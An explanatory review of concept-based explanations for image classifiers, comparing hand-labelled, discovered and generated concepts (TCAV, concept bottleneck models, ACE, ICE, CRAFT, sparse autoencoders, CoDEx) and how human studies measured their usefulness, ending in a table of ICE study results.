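# Automatically discovered and hand-labelled concepts as explanations of image classifiers in human studies

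## What is being compared and what "useful" can mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as species of bird. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process the picture through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The last layer gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the output. The numbers produced by the earlier layers are called activations. They contain the information that determines the output, but nobody can interpret them just by looking at them.

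One common kind of explanation weights each pixel by how much it mattered to the classifier's output. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, object that such weights show only which parts of a single picture were important, while people tend to think in groupings of similar examples. If the highlighted pixels lie on a bird's wing, the viewer still does not know whether the wing's colour, pattern or outline mattered. A concept explanation addresses this by explaining the output in terms of which concepts are present and how much each one counts, where a concept is a property that a person could recognise in an image, such as a colour, texture, part or object.

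A classifier might tell sparrows from terns by beak shape and wing colour. If it scores "cone-shaped beak" at 0.9 and "brown wing" at 0.8 for one photograph, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and the beak counts twice as much towards "sparrow" as the wing, then the score for "sparrow" is 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The concept explanation consists of the two contributions, 1.8 from the beak and 0.8 from the wing. Someone who sees a long, dagger-shaped beak in the photograph can tell that the beak score is wrong. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this design its current name and form. One function, g, turns the image x into concept scores, and another, f, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)). A user can overwrite a concept score and see how the class changes. Researchers can also look for concepts in a trained network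 that wasn't designed this way, where a concept usually corresponds to a direction in the activations.

A concept such as "cone-shaped beak" can be hand-labelled, discovered or generated. People choose a hand-labelled concept in advance and mark it in example images. If specialists choose it, it is called an expert-defined attribute. An algorithm finds a discovered concept in the classifier's activations, or learns it along with the classifier, without concept labels. Discovered concepts often reach the user as a handful of image patches without a name. An algorithm produces a generated concept as words, drawing on a language model, a knowledge base or people's written explanations. The question is which of these kinds serves the person using the explanation.

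### Two hand-labelled collections

Much of the work on hand-labelled concepts relies on CUB, a set of bird photographs. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Their vocabulary, taken from an online tool for identifying birds, has 28 groups of attributes, such as belly colour with its 15 options, and 312 yes-or-no attributes in total. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, marked the attributes in each photograph. The attributes are plain ones, such as "dagger beak", "brown wing" and "striped breast", which appear in the CUB list in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025).

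The workers' labels are noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned them up by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data are labelled as having black wings, every crow is given that label. They kept 112 of the 312 attributes, and evaluations of concept bottleneck models usually rely on this version. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels agree with the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from mistakes, since a single worker labelled each image. Some comes from real variation within a species, for example between the sexes, and some from attributes that the photograph does not show, such as the leg colour of a bird whose legs are hidden. A hand-labelled concept can therefore be wrong for a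 particular picture, and a participant who reads "grey leg: present" beside a bird with hidden legs may be seeing an error that came from the labels.

Broden, the other collection, covers a wider range of concepts than CUB but in less detail. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built it for *Network Dissection*, to test which units inside a network respond to which concepts. They merged five existing labelled datasets into nearly 1,200 concepts, which include scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Each concept is an English word. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". These pixel labels show where a concept is in the image, unlike CUB's attributes, although CUB separately marks the positions of 15 body parts.

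### The dispute, and why the record looks mixed

Labelling concepts by hand takes a lot of work. The labels for CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, required answers to 28 questions about each of 11,788 photographs, or some 330,000 answers. *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification* (Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) measured labelling time on a small scale with video clips. Some people marked concepts from a fixed list, while others explained a clip's label in their own words and an algorithm extracted concepts from their explanations. Writing explanations took 23.6% less time on baseball clips and 30.8% less on everyday clips, so the method reduced human work but did not eliminate it.

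A more serious complaint about hand-labelled concepts is that the list may leave out ones that matter. Jeyakumar and colleagues imagine an expert who records the wing colour of every bird but never thinks of beak colour, which the classifier might need. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden has the same weakness, because a unit that matches an understandable concept will score badly if the collection lacks that concept. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) developed their discovery method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* partly to address this problem. Automatic discovery avoids both the cost of labelling and the limits of a list, but it does not guarantee that a person who looks at the resulting patches will know what they have in common or draw the right conclusion from them.

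Studies with people should settle the matter, but they have not. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings on concept explanations as "a mixed response", favourable in one study and unfavourable in three. None of the four studies compared hand-labelled with discovered concepts, so they don't show which kind is more useful.

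In the favourable study, Jeyakumar and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four explanations for a video's label, and the concepts in all four came from the same pool of written explanations. Of the three studies that Furby and colleagues count as unfavourable, *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) used CUB attributes in every condition and varied the classifier that combined them, the explanation method and the number of terms in the explanation. *X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used motion-sensor and sound recordings and concepts that people had specified. Calling that study unfavourable is odd, since participants chose its concept explanations over explanations based on the raw signal in 72% to 88% of comparisons. The explanation that did poorly came from an ordinary concept bottleneck model and listed the events in a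 recording but not their order. Only *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested discovered concepts, and it did not compare them with hand-labelled ones.

Each of the four teams varied a different thing, so one would expect mixed results. They also measured different things. Two teams asked people which explanation they preferred, one asked people to predict the classifier's output, and one asked people to find out what the classifier relied on.

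### Five meanings of "useful"

| Useful because it is… | What the participant does | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recognisable | Picks the one image that lacks the concept (an intruder test), or names the concept | People see a common property in the examples |
| Preferred | Chooses between explanations or rates them | People find one explanation clearer or more convincing |
| Helpful for predicting the model | Uses explanations to say what the model will output (forward prediction) | People have grasped how concepts lead to outputs |
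| Helpful for finding biases | Says which image properties the model relies on (bias discovery) | People can spot reliance on the wrong things |
| Helpful for making decisions | Classifies images with the model's help | Person and model together get more cases right |

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they are to real use. The most demanding evaluations test the explanation in a real application, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Cheaper studies give people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The cheapest use no people and rely on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features a model uses. Almost all the human studies named so far used simplified tasks. The exception is Furby and colleagues, who recruited dermatology clinicians for one of their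 two experiments. Doshi-Velez and Kim treat it as an open problem which parts of a real task a simplified one must preserve, and there are concrete reasons to worry about this when the explanations use concepts.

In a recognition task, a person can see that five patches out of six show stripes without learning whether the classifier uses stripes. Sixt and colleagues call such tasks an oversimplification for this reason. Doshi-Velez and Kim, however, treat the intruder test as a form of forward prediction. Their example comes from topic models, which are algorithms that sort words into themes. The group of words is the model's output, so spotting the intruder means telling real output from corrupted output. The argument is weaker for image classifiers, because the participant sees examples of a concept and never a predicted class.

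When people are asked which explanation they prefer, there is no right answer, so they can choose a neat one that misdescribes the classifier. Forward prediction is checked against the classifier's actual output, but someone who predicts that output perfectly also predicts the classifier's errors, and makes better decisions only by recognising them as errors. Furby and colleagues found that concept explanations increased people's agreement with the model but did not make them significantly more accurate.

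The tasks also require different knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that finding a bias requires knowing what a model does in general, while justifying a decision requires knowing the reasons for that one case, perhaps within seconds at a bedside. A concept that fails in one study may also still be useful elsewhere. For example, a dermatologist might make good use of a concept that no lay participant could name.

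### How to read the studies

A percentage of correct answers means little without the chance level, the score expected from blind guessing. Sixt and colleagues showed people pictures of abstract animals made of blocks and asked whether each of five properties, such as colour or the position of the legs, was relevant or irrelevant to a classifier. With two possible answers, chance was 50%, but participants who saw discovered concepts scored about 32%. A score that far below chance means that something in the explanations, or in how people read them, led participants to wrong answers.

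Each of the 240 participants in that experiment saw only one kind of explanation, which makes it a between-subjects design. In a within-subjects design, the same people go through every condition. A between-subjects design keeps participants from applying what they learned from one explanation to the next, but it needs more participants, and the groups may differ by chance.

The choice of control condition can decide a study's result. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used two controls when they asked people to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Participants who worked alone got 76% right, those who saw only the model's verdict got 81%, and those who saw both the verdict and the concepts got 83%. The concepts seem to add seven points when compared with working alone, but only two when compared with seeing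 the verdict alone, and that two-point difference was not statistically significant. Studies of assisted decisions therefore need a verdict-only group to separate the effect of the concepts from that of the verdict.

High scores can be as uninformative as low ones. In Ghorbani and colleagues' intruder test, participants looked for the odd image among six, so chance was about 17%. They were right 99% of the time with discovered concepts and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. Because both scores were so close to 100%, the test was too easy to reveal a real difference between the two kinds of concept, a problem known as a ceiling effect.

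Preference studies often use forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the options. The *X-CHAR* participants had two options and those of Jeyakumar and colleagues had four, so people with no preference would have picked each option 50% and 25% of the time, respectively. Forced choice shows how the options rank against each other, but not whether any of them is good.

The intruder test is easy, but it offers a rare head-to-head comparison, because the same people did the same task with both kinds of concept. Where no such study exists, the comparison has to be indirect, drawn from separate studies that each tested one kind, and it is easy to get wrong. In Dubey and colleagues' study, participants given CUB attributes predicted the classifier's output correctly 71% of the time in the best condition. In Sixt and colleagues' study, participants given discovered concepts scored 32%.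 Chance was 50% in both. The 39-point gap appears to favour hand-labelled concepts, but the two studies don't show how much of it, if any, is due to where the concepts came from. Dubey and colleagues' participants predicted outputs for birds, while Sixt and colleagues' participants judged which properties of block animals mattered. Dubey and colleagues also dropped everyone who got the first question wrong. Any of these differences could account for some of the gap.

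## How concepts are labelled by hand and how they are obtained automatically

How a concept is obtained usually determines the form in which people see it. They see hand-labelled concepts as words and discovered ones mostly as unnamed image patches. A study that compares the two kinds may therefore be comparing words with pictures, which is hard to notice without some knowledge of the methods.

### Hand-labelled concepts

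One way to label a concept by hand is to collect pictures of it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which measures how sensitive a trained classifier is to a concept the user chooses. The user collects pictures of the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures. Thirty pictures from an image search were enough in some experiments, and the pictures need not come from the classifier's training data.

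TCAV runs each picture through the classifier and records the m activations at one layer, so each picture becomes a point in m-dimensional space. It then trains a second, linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side.

The next step is to see whether a small move in that direction would raise the score for a class. Write h(a) for the score for "zebra" when the layer's activations are a, and v for the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The directional derivative is

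S = lim (ε→0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

where the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. Suppose the layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8). For a zebra photograph with gradient (2, −1), S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. For another with gradient (1, −1), S = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the same step lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative. If 80 out of 100 zebra photographs have one, "striped" scores 0.8 for "zebra". Only the sign counts, so a concept that lifts every zebra's score by a hair gets 1.0, while one that strongly lifts half of them gets 0.5.

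Any set of pictures yields a vector, even a random set. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeat the training 500 times with new random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes can still be misnamed. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector trained on photographs of "CEOs", the top three were pinstripes. Whatever word the user chooses, the vector captures what the example pictures have in common, which here probably included suits.

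TCAV leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas a concept bottleneck model, f(g(x)), has the concepts built in. First g scores the concepts, then f computes the class from those scores. To make such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match its concept's labels. The labels are needed only during training, because g then predicts the concepts for new images.

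They trained the two stages in three ways. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels, and g learns separately to predict the concepts from images. In the sequential version, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes. The joint version trains both at once and minimises the class error plus λ times the concept error, so when λ is small, g can predict the concepts less accurately if that reduces the class error. This flexibility improves classification somewhat. On the CUB bird dataset, the joint model had a species classification error of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 17.5% for an ordinary network.

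A person corrects a concept by overwriting g's score and letting f compute the class again. For the bird whose dagger-shaped beak was mistaken for a cone-shaped one with a score of 0.9, changing that score to 0 lowers the total for "sparrow" from 2.6 to 0.8, so another species may now score highest. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with a program that filled in the true values from the labels. One model used ten clinical concepts to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3. Correcting two of them reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several such groups to see a large gain.

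In a joint x-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones slightly increased the error, because the neurons no longer represented the concepts they were named after. A user who sees "bone spur: 0.8" cannot tell from the screen whether the neuron still represents bone spurs.

TCAV has a related weakness, since an ordinary network may never have learned the concept the user has in mind. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the 112 bird attributes from an ordinary network's activations. The classifiers got 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. If specialists already know which concepts matter, it seems better to train the network on them than to hope it learns them on its own.

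### Discovered concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues kept TCAV's scoring but automated the collection of pictures. Their method, ACE (automated concept-based explanation), starts from 50 training images of one class. An algorithm divides each image into 15 segments, then again into 50 and into 80. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, medium ones parts, and small ones textures. This produces 145 segments per image and about 7,250 for the class. ACE enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, fills the empty space with grey, and records the classifier's activations at a late layer.

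ACE uses k-means to sort the segments into 25 clusters by their distance in activation space, because segments with similar activations tend to look alike to people. K-means assigns each segment to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the mean of its segments' activations, and repeats both steps.

ACE removes outliers in two steps. It first keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre. It then drops clusters that are rare in the class, such as a dozen segments of the same lawn from a single photograph. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images, if it has over 50 segments and they come from more than a quarter of the images, or if it has over 100 segments. These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since none has more than 40 segments afterwards. ACE therefore keeps at most 1,000 of the 7,250 segments, or about 14%.

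In the last step, each surviving cluster replaces the hand-collected pictures in TCAV and receives a score for the class. For "police van", the high-scoring clusters included tyres and the police logo. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. This example favours automatic discovery, since someone listing concepts for "basketball" by hand could easily have left out jerseys. But ACE returned only patches, and the researchers had to look at them and supply the word "jersey" themselves.

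ACE sometimes returns near-duplicate concepts, such as separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea. It also can't find properties that don't appear as a group of pixels, such as the symmetry of a face.

#### Factorising the activations

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, objected that ACE offers no way back. Nobody can recompute the classifier's output from a set of clusters, so nobody can say how much the explanation has left out. Their own method, ICE, works on the feature map, the coarse grid that a late layer of an image network lays over the picture. Each position on the grid has a list of activations, one for each of the layer's channels. ICE stacks the lists from all positions in all images of a class as the rows of a table V and looks for two smaller tables, S and P, such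 that

V = SP + U, with no negative numbers in S or P,

and with the remainder U as small as possible. This is non-negative matrix factorisation. Each row of P is a concept, expressed as a direction in activation space, and each row of S gives the amount of every concept at one position.

This made-up example uses a zebra photograph with three grid positions, three channels and two concepts, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), which are the rows of P.

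| Grid position | Activations (row of V) | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flank | 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ground | 0, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Legs in tall grass | 4, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is 2 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3) = (4, 4, 6). A person looking at where each concept is strong would probably call the first "stripes" and the second "grass". The fit is exact, so U is zero, which never happens with real activations.

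Many networks finish by averaging each channel over the positions and multiplying the average by a weight. If the weights for "zebra" are 0.5, 1 and −0.5, stripes have a weight of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 2, and grass has a weight of 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The average amount of each concept over the three positions is 1, so stripes add 2 to the zebra score, grass subtracts 0.5, and the total is 1.5. Calculating the score directly from the channel averages, which are 2, 2 and 3, also gives 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × (−0.5) = 1.5. The explanation is invertible in this sense. With real data, the two scores differ because of U, and the difference measures what the explanation has lost.

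Because negative numbers are not allowed, concepts can only add to the activations and never cancel each other out, which suits the idea of a picture made of parts. K-means is a cruder version of this method in which every position has an amount of 1 for one concept and 0 for all the others, so the legs in tall grass would have to count as either stripes or grass. Zhang and colleagues compared how well different factorisations reproduced the classifier's outputs. Principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers, did best, the non-negative version was close behind, and clustering did worst.

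ICE shows each concept as a few training images, highlighting the positions with a high amount of the concept. Someone still has to decide how many concepts to extract, and extracting one more can change all the others.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) builds on both ACE and ICE. Like ACE, it works with pieces of images, but it uses plain rectangular crops and so avoids the grey filling, which the classifier might react to. Like ICE, it factorises the activations into non-negative amounts and directions. It uses images that the classifier assigned to the class, correctly or not, because the aim is to explain the model, not the labels. It also adds three things.

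A concept may look incoherent because the late layers of a network blend distinct properties in predicting a class. In that case, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the largest amount of the concept and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. CRAFT's second addition is a different measure of importance. Fel and colleagues consider the derivatives in TCAV too noisy, and noisier the further a layer is from the output. CRAFT instead repeatedly multiplies the amounts of all the concepts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how the output changes. A concept's importance, its total Sobol index, is the average variance that remains in the output when every other concept is held fixed, divided by the total variance. If the output's variance is 10, and an average variance of 6 remains when only "dirt" varies, "dirt" has an index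 of 0.6.

The third addition is a heat map for each concept that shows where it occurs in a new image. In one example, a network mistook an astronaut on the moon for a shovel. An ordinary heat map showed only which parts of the image the network relied on. CRAFT produced a separate map for each of its two leading concepts, patches that looked like dirt and patches that looked like ski pants. Both are common in photographs of people shovelling.

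#### Concepts learned together with the classifier

The methods so far look for concepts in a network that is already trained. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, a concept bottleneck model that learns its concepts and trains the network together, without concept labels. The developer sets only the number of concepts, which is 20 for handwritten digits and 50 for birds and everyday objects. Each concept is a vector learned during training. For a new image, BotCL compares each vector with the activations at every grid position to map where the concept appears. It then condenses each map into one number between 0 and 1, and a single layer of weights turns these numbers into class scores.

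The design alone does not make a vector correspond to anything a person would recognise, so the training includes several penalties. For photographs, one penalty pushes concept scores to be similar within a class and different between classes. For digits, the model must instead reconstruct the image from its concept scores alone. Further penalties push regions that share a concept to look alike, different concepts to cover different things, and scores towards 0 or 1.

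In images of digits, one automatically discovered concept covered the lower end of the vertical stroke in a 9. When Wang and colleagues set that concept to zero, the redrawn digit looked like a 0. Another concept seems to have represented the absence of the stroke that would close the top of a 7 into a circle. Such a concept may be useful to the classifier, but highlighting part of an image is a poor way to show people that something is missing.

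#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder expands a list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises or caps the number of nonzero entries. Each entry has a fixed direction in activation space, and the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of the nonzero entries' directions. The method is similar in principle to ICE, but there can be thousands of concepts, and any one piece of an image uses only a few.

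Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained such an autoencoder on CLIP, a network trained on image-text pairs to give an image and a fitting description similar lists of numbers. Their autoencoder has 8,192 concepts and uses about 12 for each small patch of an image. During training, the first part of the concept list must also rebuild the activations on its own, so the early entries learn coarse concepts and the later ones add detail.

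CLIP puts words and images in the same space, so software can name a concept by finding the word whose direction is closest to the concept's. This worked for the coarse concepts but failed for the fine ones, which contain only what the coarse ones leave out. Wittenmayer and colleagues fixed this by finding which concepts always accompany which others and adding the parent's direction to the fine concept's before looking up the word. For example, the direction for "sailboat" is the direction for "boat" plus the remainder.

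*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) also starts from an autoencoder on CLIP but uses language models to name the concepts. For each concept, a model that accepts images describes the pictures that activate the concept most. A second model condenses the descriptions into short phrases and grades them, giving high grades only to phrases that name something visible, help to tell the classes apart and do not describe a shortcut such as the background. An algorithm selects the phrases whose CLIP vectors together best rebuild those of the images, and a linear layer computes the class from the rebuilt vectors. The user therefore sees generated concepts derived from the discovered ones.

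The names do not always fit. The three leading concepts for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The filter against shortcuts is a more serious problem for anyone looking for biases. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, the user most needs to see the concept "grass", but the grading would tend to remove it.

### Generated concepts

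Other methods start from words. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) prompts the language model GPT-3 for factual sentences about each class to use as candidate concepts. Its method, LaBo, then selects a subset using a score that favours sentences that single out a class and differ from those already chosen. For example, "a bird with red wings" adds almost nothing once "its wings are red" has been chosen. CLIP measures how well each selected sentence fits an image, and a bottleneck uses these measurements as concept scores. Across 11 datasets, with one labelled image per class, LaBo was 11.7% more accurate on average than a linear classifier without concepts.

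However, GPT-3 writes its sentences without receiving the images as input. Gong and colleagues complain that the resulting lists include things no photograph shows, such as the taste of a dish or the behaviour of a bird. CLIP still computes a score for "tastes sweet", and the explanation includes that score.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes how to turn an existing network into a bottleneck model. GPT-3 again lists the concepts when prompted about the classes. CLIP then scores every training image for every concept by taking the dot product of the image's vector and the concept's text vector. The network gets a new layer with one neuron per concept, which is trained so that each neuron's activations rise and fall across the images with CLIP's scores for its concept. If CLIP gives three photographs scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.27 for "striped", the "striped" neuron's activation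 should be high for the first and third and low for the second.

The measure of agreement comes from CLIP-Dissect, a technique for naming neurons. According to *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), CLIP-Dissect compares a neuron's activations over a set of images with CLIP's scores for every concept on a list and picks the concept that matches best. Label-free bottlenecks instead choose the concept first and train the neuron to match it. The layer that computes the class has few non-zero weights, which, as the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes, limits the number of concepts behind each decision. Despite the name "label-free", the images do get concept labels. CLIP supplies them, so the neuron learns any mistakes CLIP makes, such as confusing stripes with checks.

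Concept induction uses logic instead of a language model. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and a knowledge base, and searches for a description that can be proved from the knowledge base for every positive example and for no negative one. *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) introduced ECII, a fast approximate version. ECII considers only descriptions that consist of classes, possibly with exceptions, joined by "or", such as "vehicle but not bicycle, or boat".

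*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) applies ECII to single neurons in an image classifier. The knowledge base is a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. The images come from ADE20K, which lists the objects in each picture, and each listed object, such as "door", links to the class of that name. Suppose a neuron responds to pictures with a sedan, a lorry and a bus, but not to pictures of trees or beds. The hierarchy places all three under "vehicle", so ECII can return "vehicle" even if no annotator wrote that word. It cannot return anything about objects the annotators left out. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) uses the same images and hierarchy.

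### Concepts from written explanations

CoDEx, the method of Jeyakumar and colleagues, gets its concepts from people without asking them for any. Crowd workers watch a short video and explain in their own words why it has its label, for example why a baseball clip shows a strike. The algorithm then works through six steps:

1. Cleaning removes explanations that belong to corrupted or unlabelled videos.
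2. Extraction splits the sentences with a grammar parser and keeps fragments with a noun or pronoun followed by certain kinds of word, such as "the batter hit the ball".
3. Completion searches all the explanations for each fragment, in case the parser cut it in two elsewhere.
4. Grouping merges fragments that mean the same thing.
5. Pruning keeps a small set of groups that together carry most of the information about the label.
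6. Vectorisation turns each explanation into a row of ones and zeros, one for each remaining concept.

Grouping the fragments is delicate because two of them may differ by a single word but mean opposite things, such as that the ball is inside or outside the strike zone. CoDEx keeps such fragments apart by calculating the distance between them from both their wording and the labels of the videos they came with. For baseball, it reduced 1,885 fragments to 225 groups and then to 78 concepts. For clips of everyday life, it reduced 1,678 fragments to 104 groups and then to 62 concepts. CoDEx names each group after its most frequent phrase, so a group about outfielders in general may be named "left fielder".

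A bottleneck model then learns to predict the rows of ones and zeros from the videos. A zero means only that nobody mentioned the concept. If a worker explains a strike by the position of the ball and doesn't mention the batter, the batter gets a zero despite being plainly visible.

The savings in labelling time, 23.6% for baseball and 30.8% for the everyday clips, come from surveys of ten videos each. The surveys compared writing explanations with marking concepts from a list. The baseball list had 30 concepts suggested by a baseball expert, and the everyday list had the 62 concepts that CoDEx had extracted. The second comparison is strange, because that list would not exist without the explanations. The times also exclude the expert's work on the baseball list, so they understate how long hand-labelling takes. They understate the time for CoDEx too, because they exclude the screening of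 more than 450 people to find 150 who knew enough about baseball to explain the clips.

### The human work in automatic methods

These methods usually automate only one of several steps, and people still choose the layer, the images and the cut-offs. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, reports that users of ICE and CRAFT pick the number of concepts for each class by looking at the results. (It also describes ICE as cutting images into segments as ACE does, although Zhang and colleagues explicitly replaced the segments with grid positions.) The paper's own method, ABC, tries a range of numbers and keeps the set whose patches resemble each other most. It then discards concepts with an internal similarity below 0.5 and merges pairs with a similarity above 0.85. People set the range and both thresholds.

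Automatic discovery often still leaves people to name the concepts. ACE, ICE, CRAFT and BotCL all present concepts as pictures, so everyone who reads the explanation has to find words for them, whereas an annotator who labels concepts by hand does this once. When software names the concepts, it relies on earlier human work, such as the texts that came with CLIP's training images or the object lists in ADE20K.

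Labelling concepts by hand takes work, but it can reduce the amount of training data needed. On the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. They found no such saving on the bird photographs. They also point out that a doctor who has to look at an x-ray anyway may need little extra time to note down a few concepts.

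| Method | Who or what supplies the vocabulary | Who or what labels the images | Who or what names the concept | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | The user | The user, by collecting example pictures | The user | A word with a score |
| Concept bottleneck model | Specialists or dataset makers | Annotators, for the training images | Specialists or dataset makers | Words with scores |
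| ACE | The classifier's activations | Clustering | The viewer | Image patches |
| ICE | The classifier's activations | Matrix factorisation | The viewer | Images with highlighted regions |
| CRAFT | The classifier's activations | Matrix factorisation | The viewer | Image crops and heat maps |
| BotCL | Training, for a preset number of concepts | The model itself, guided by class labels | The viewer | Images with highlighted regions |
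| Sparse autoencoder (Wittenmayer and colleagues) | CLIP's activations | The autoencoder | CLIP, from a word list | Words and highlighted regions |
| Sparse autoencoder (Gong and colleagues) | CLIP's activations, filtered by a language model | An algorithm that rebuilds CLIP's image vectors | Language models | Phrases |
| LaBo | GPT-3 | CLIP | GPT-3 | Sentences |
| Label-free bottleneck | GPT-3 | CLIP | GPT-3 | Words or short phrases |
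| ECII | A class hierarchy from Wikipedia | The annotators of ADE20K | The hierarchy | Words |
| CoDEx | Crowd workers, in their explanations | The same explanations | The most frequent phrase in each group | Phrases |

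## Tests of whether people recognise and name the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues used an intruder test to compare discovered concepts from ACE with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. After four practice questions, 30 people each answered 15 questions on the ACE concepts and 15 on the Broden concepts. They scored 99% on the discovered concepts and 97% on the hand-labelled ones. Both scores are close to the maximum, and they differ by only about nine answers out of 450.

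The task also suits ACE because its clustering selects segments that look alike, whereas Broden's annotators label a leg as "leg" whatever it looks like. An intruder is easier to spot among five near-identical tyres than among the legs of five different animals, but that doesn't make "leg" a worse concept.

Ghorbani and colleagues conclude only that ACE's segments are coherent. They report that ACE occasionally returns a concept with no obvious common property, but never among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes they examined. A test of 15 discovered concepts could easily miss failures that rare.

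In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested 72 people, mostly men and mostly in their twenties. Their model, LCBM, learns its concepts together with the classifier, as BotCL does, but represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. Each participant answered 18 questions, half about LCBM's concepts and half about BotCL's. Some questions asked participants to find the intruder among five images. Others showed them four images of a concept and asked them to choose another that belonged with it, with wrong options drawn from the model's other concepts. The rest asked them to name the concept.

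Participants were up to 25% more accurate at finding the intruder with LCBM's concepts than with BotCL's, and up to 64% more accurate at completing the set. The typical advantage was probably smaller. The study did not test hand-labelled concepts or random sets of images, so it does not show how either discovery method compares with them.

One of the sample questions also shows how a correct answer can mislead. The intruder is the only bird in the set and the only animal with a black coat, so someone who thinks the concept is "mammal" and someone who thinks it is "pale fur" will both pick the right image.

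### Matching a picture to its concept

Zhang and colleagues used a more demanding task to evaluate ICE. Participants saw an image with one region highlighted and chose which of five discovered concepts the region matched. All five concepts came from the same class, and each was shown as five example images with highlighted regions. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

The 157 participants were split into nine groups, one for each combination of three classifiers and three ways of extracting concepts. The extraction methods were non-negative matrix factorisation, which is ICE's own method, k-means clustering, which stood in for ACE, and principal component analysis (PCA). Two of the classifiers, ResNet50 and Inception-V3, were trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs of objects and animals. The third was a ResNet50 trained on the CUB bird photographs. After five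 practice images, each person matched 15 test images and reported how confident they were. The table gives the average accuracy, with the average confidence in brackets.

| Classifier | Factorisation | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% (77.7%) | 66.3% (75.6%) | 37.8% (78.3%) |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% (69.3%) | 44.8% (75.1%) | 40.0% (76.0%) |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% (79.5%) | 78.6% (75.0%) | 57.0% (61.1%) |

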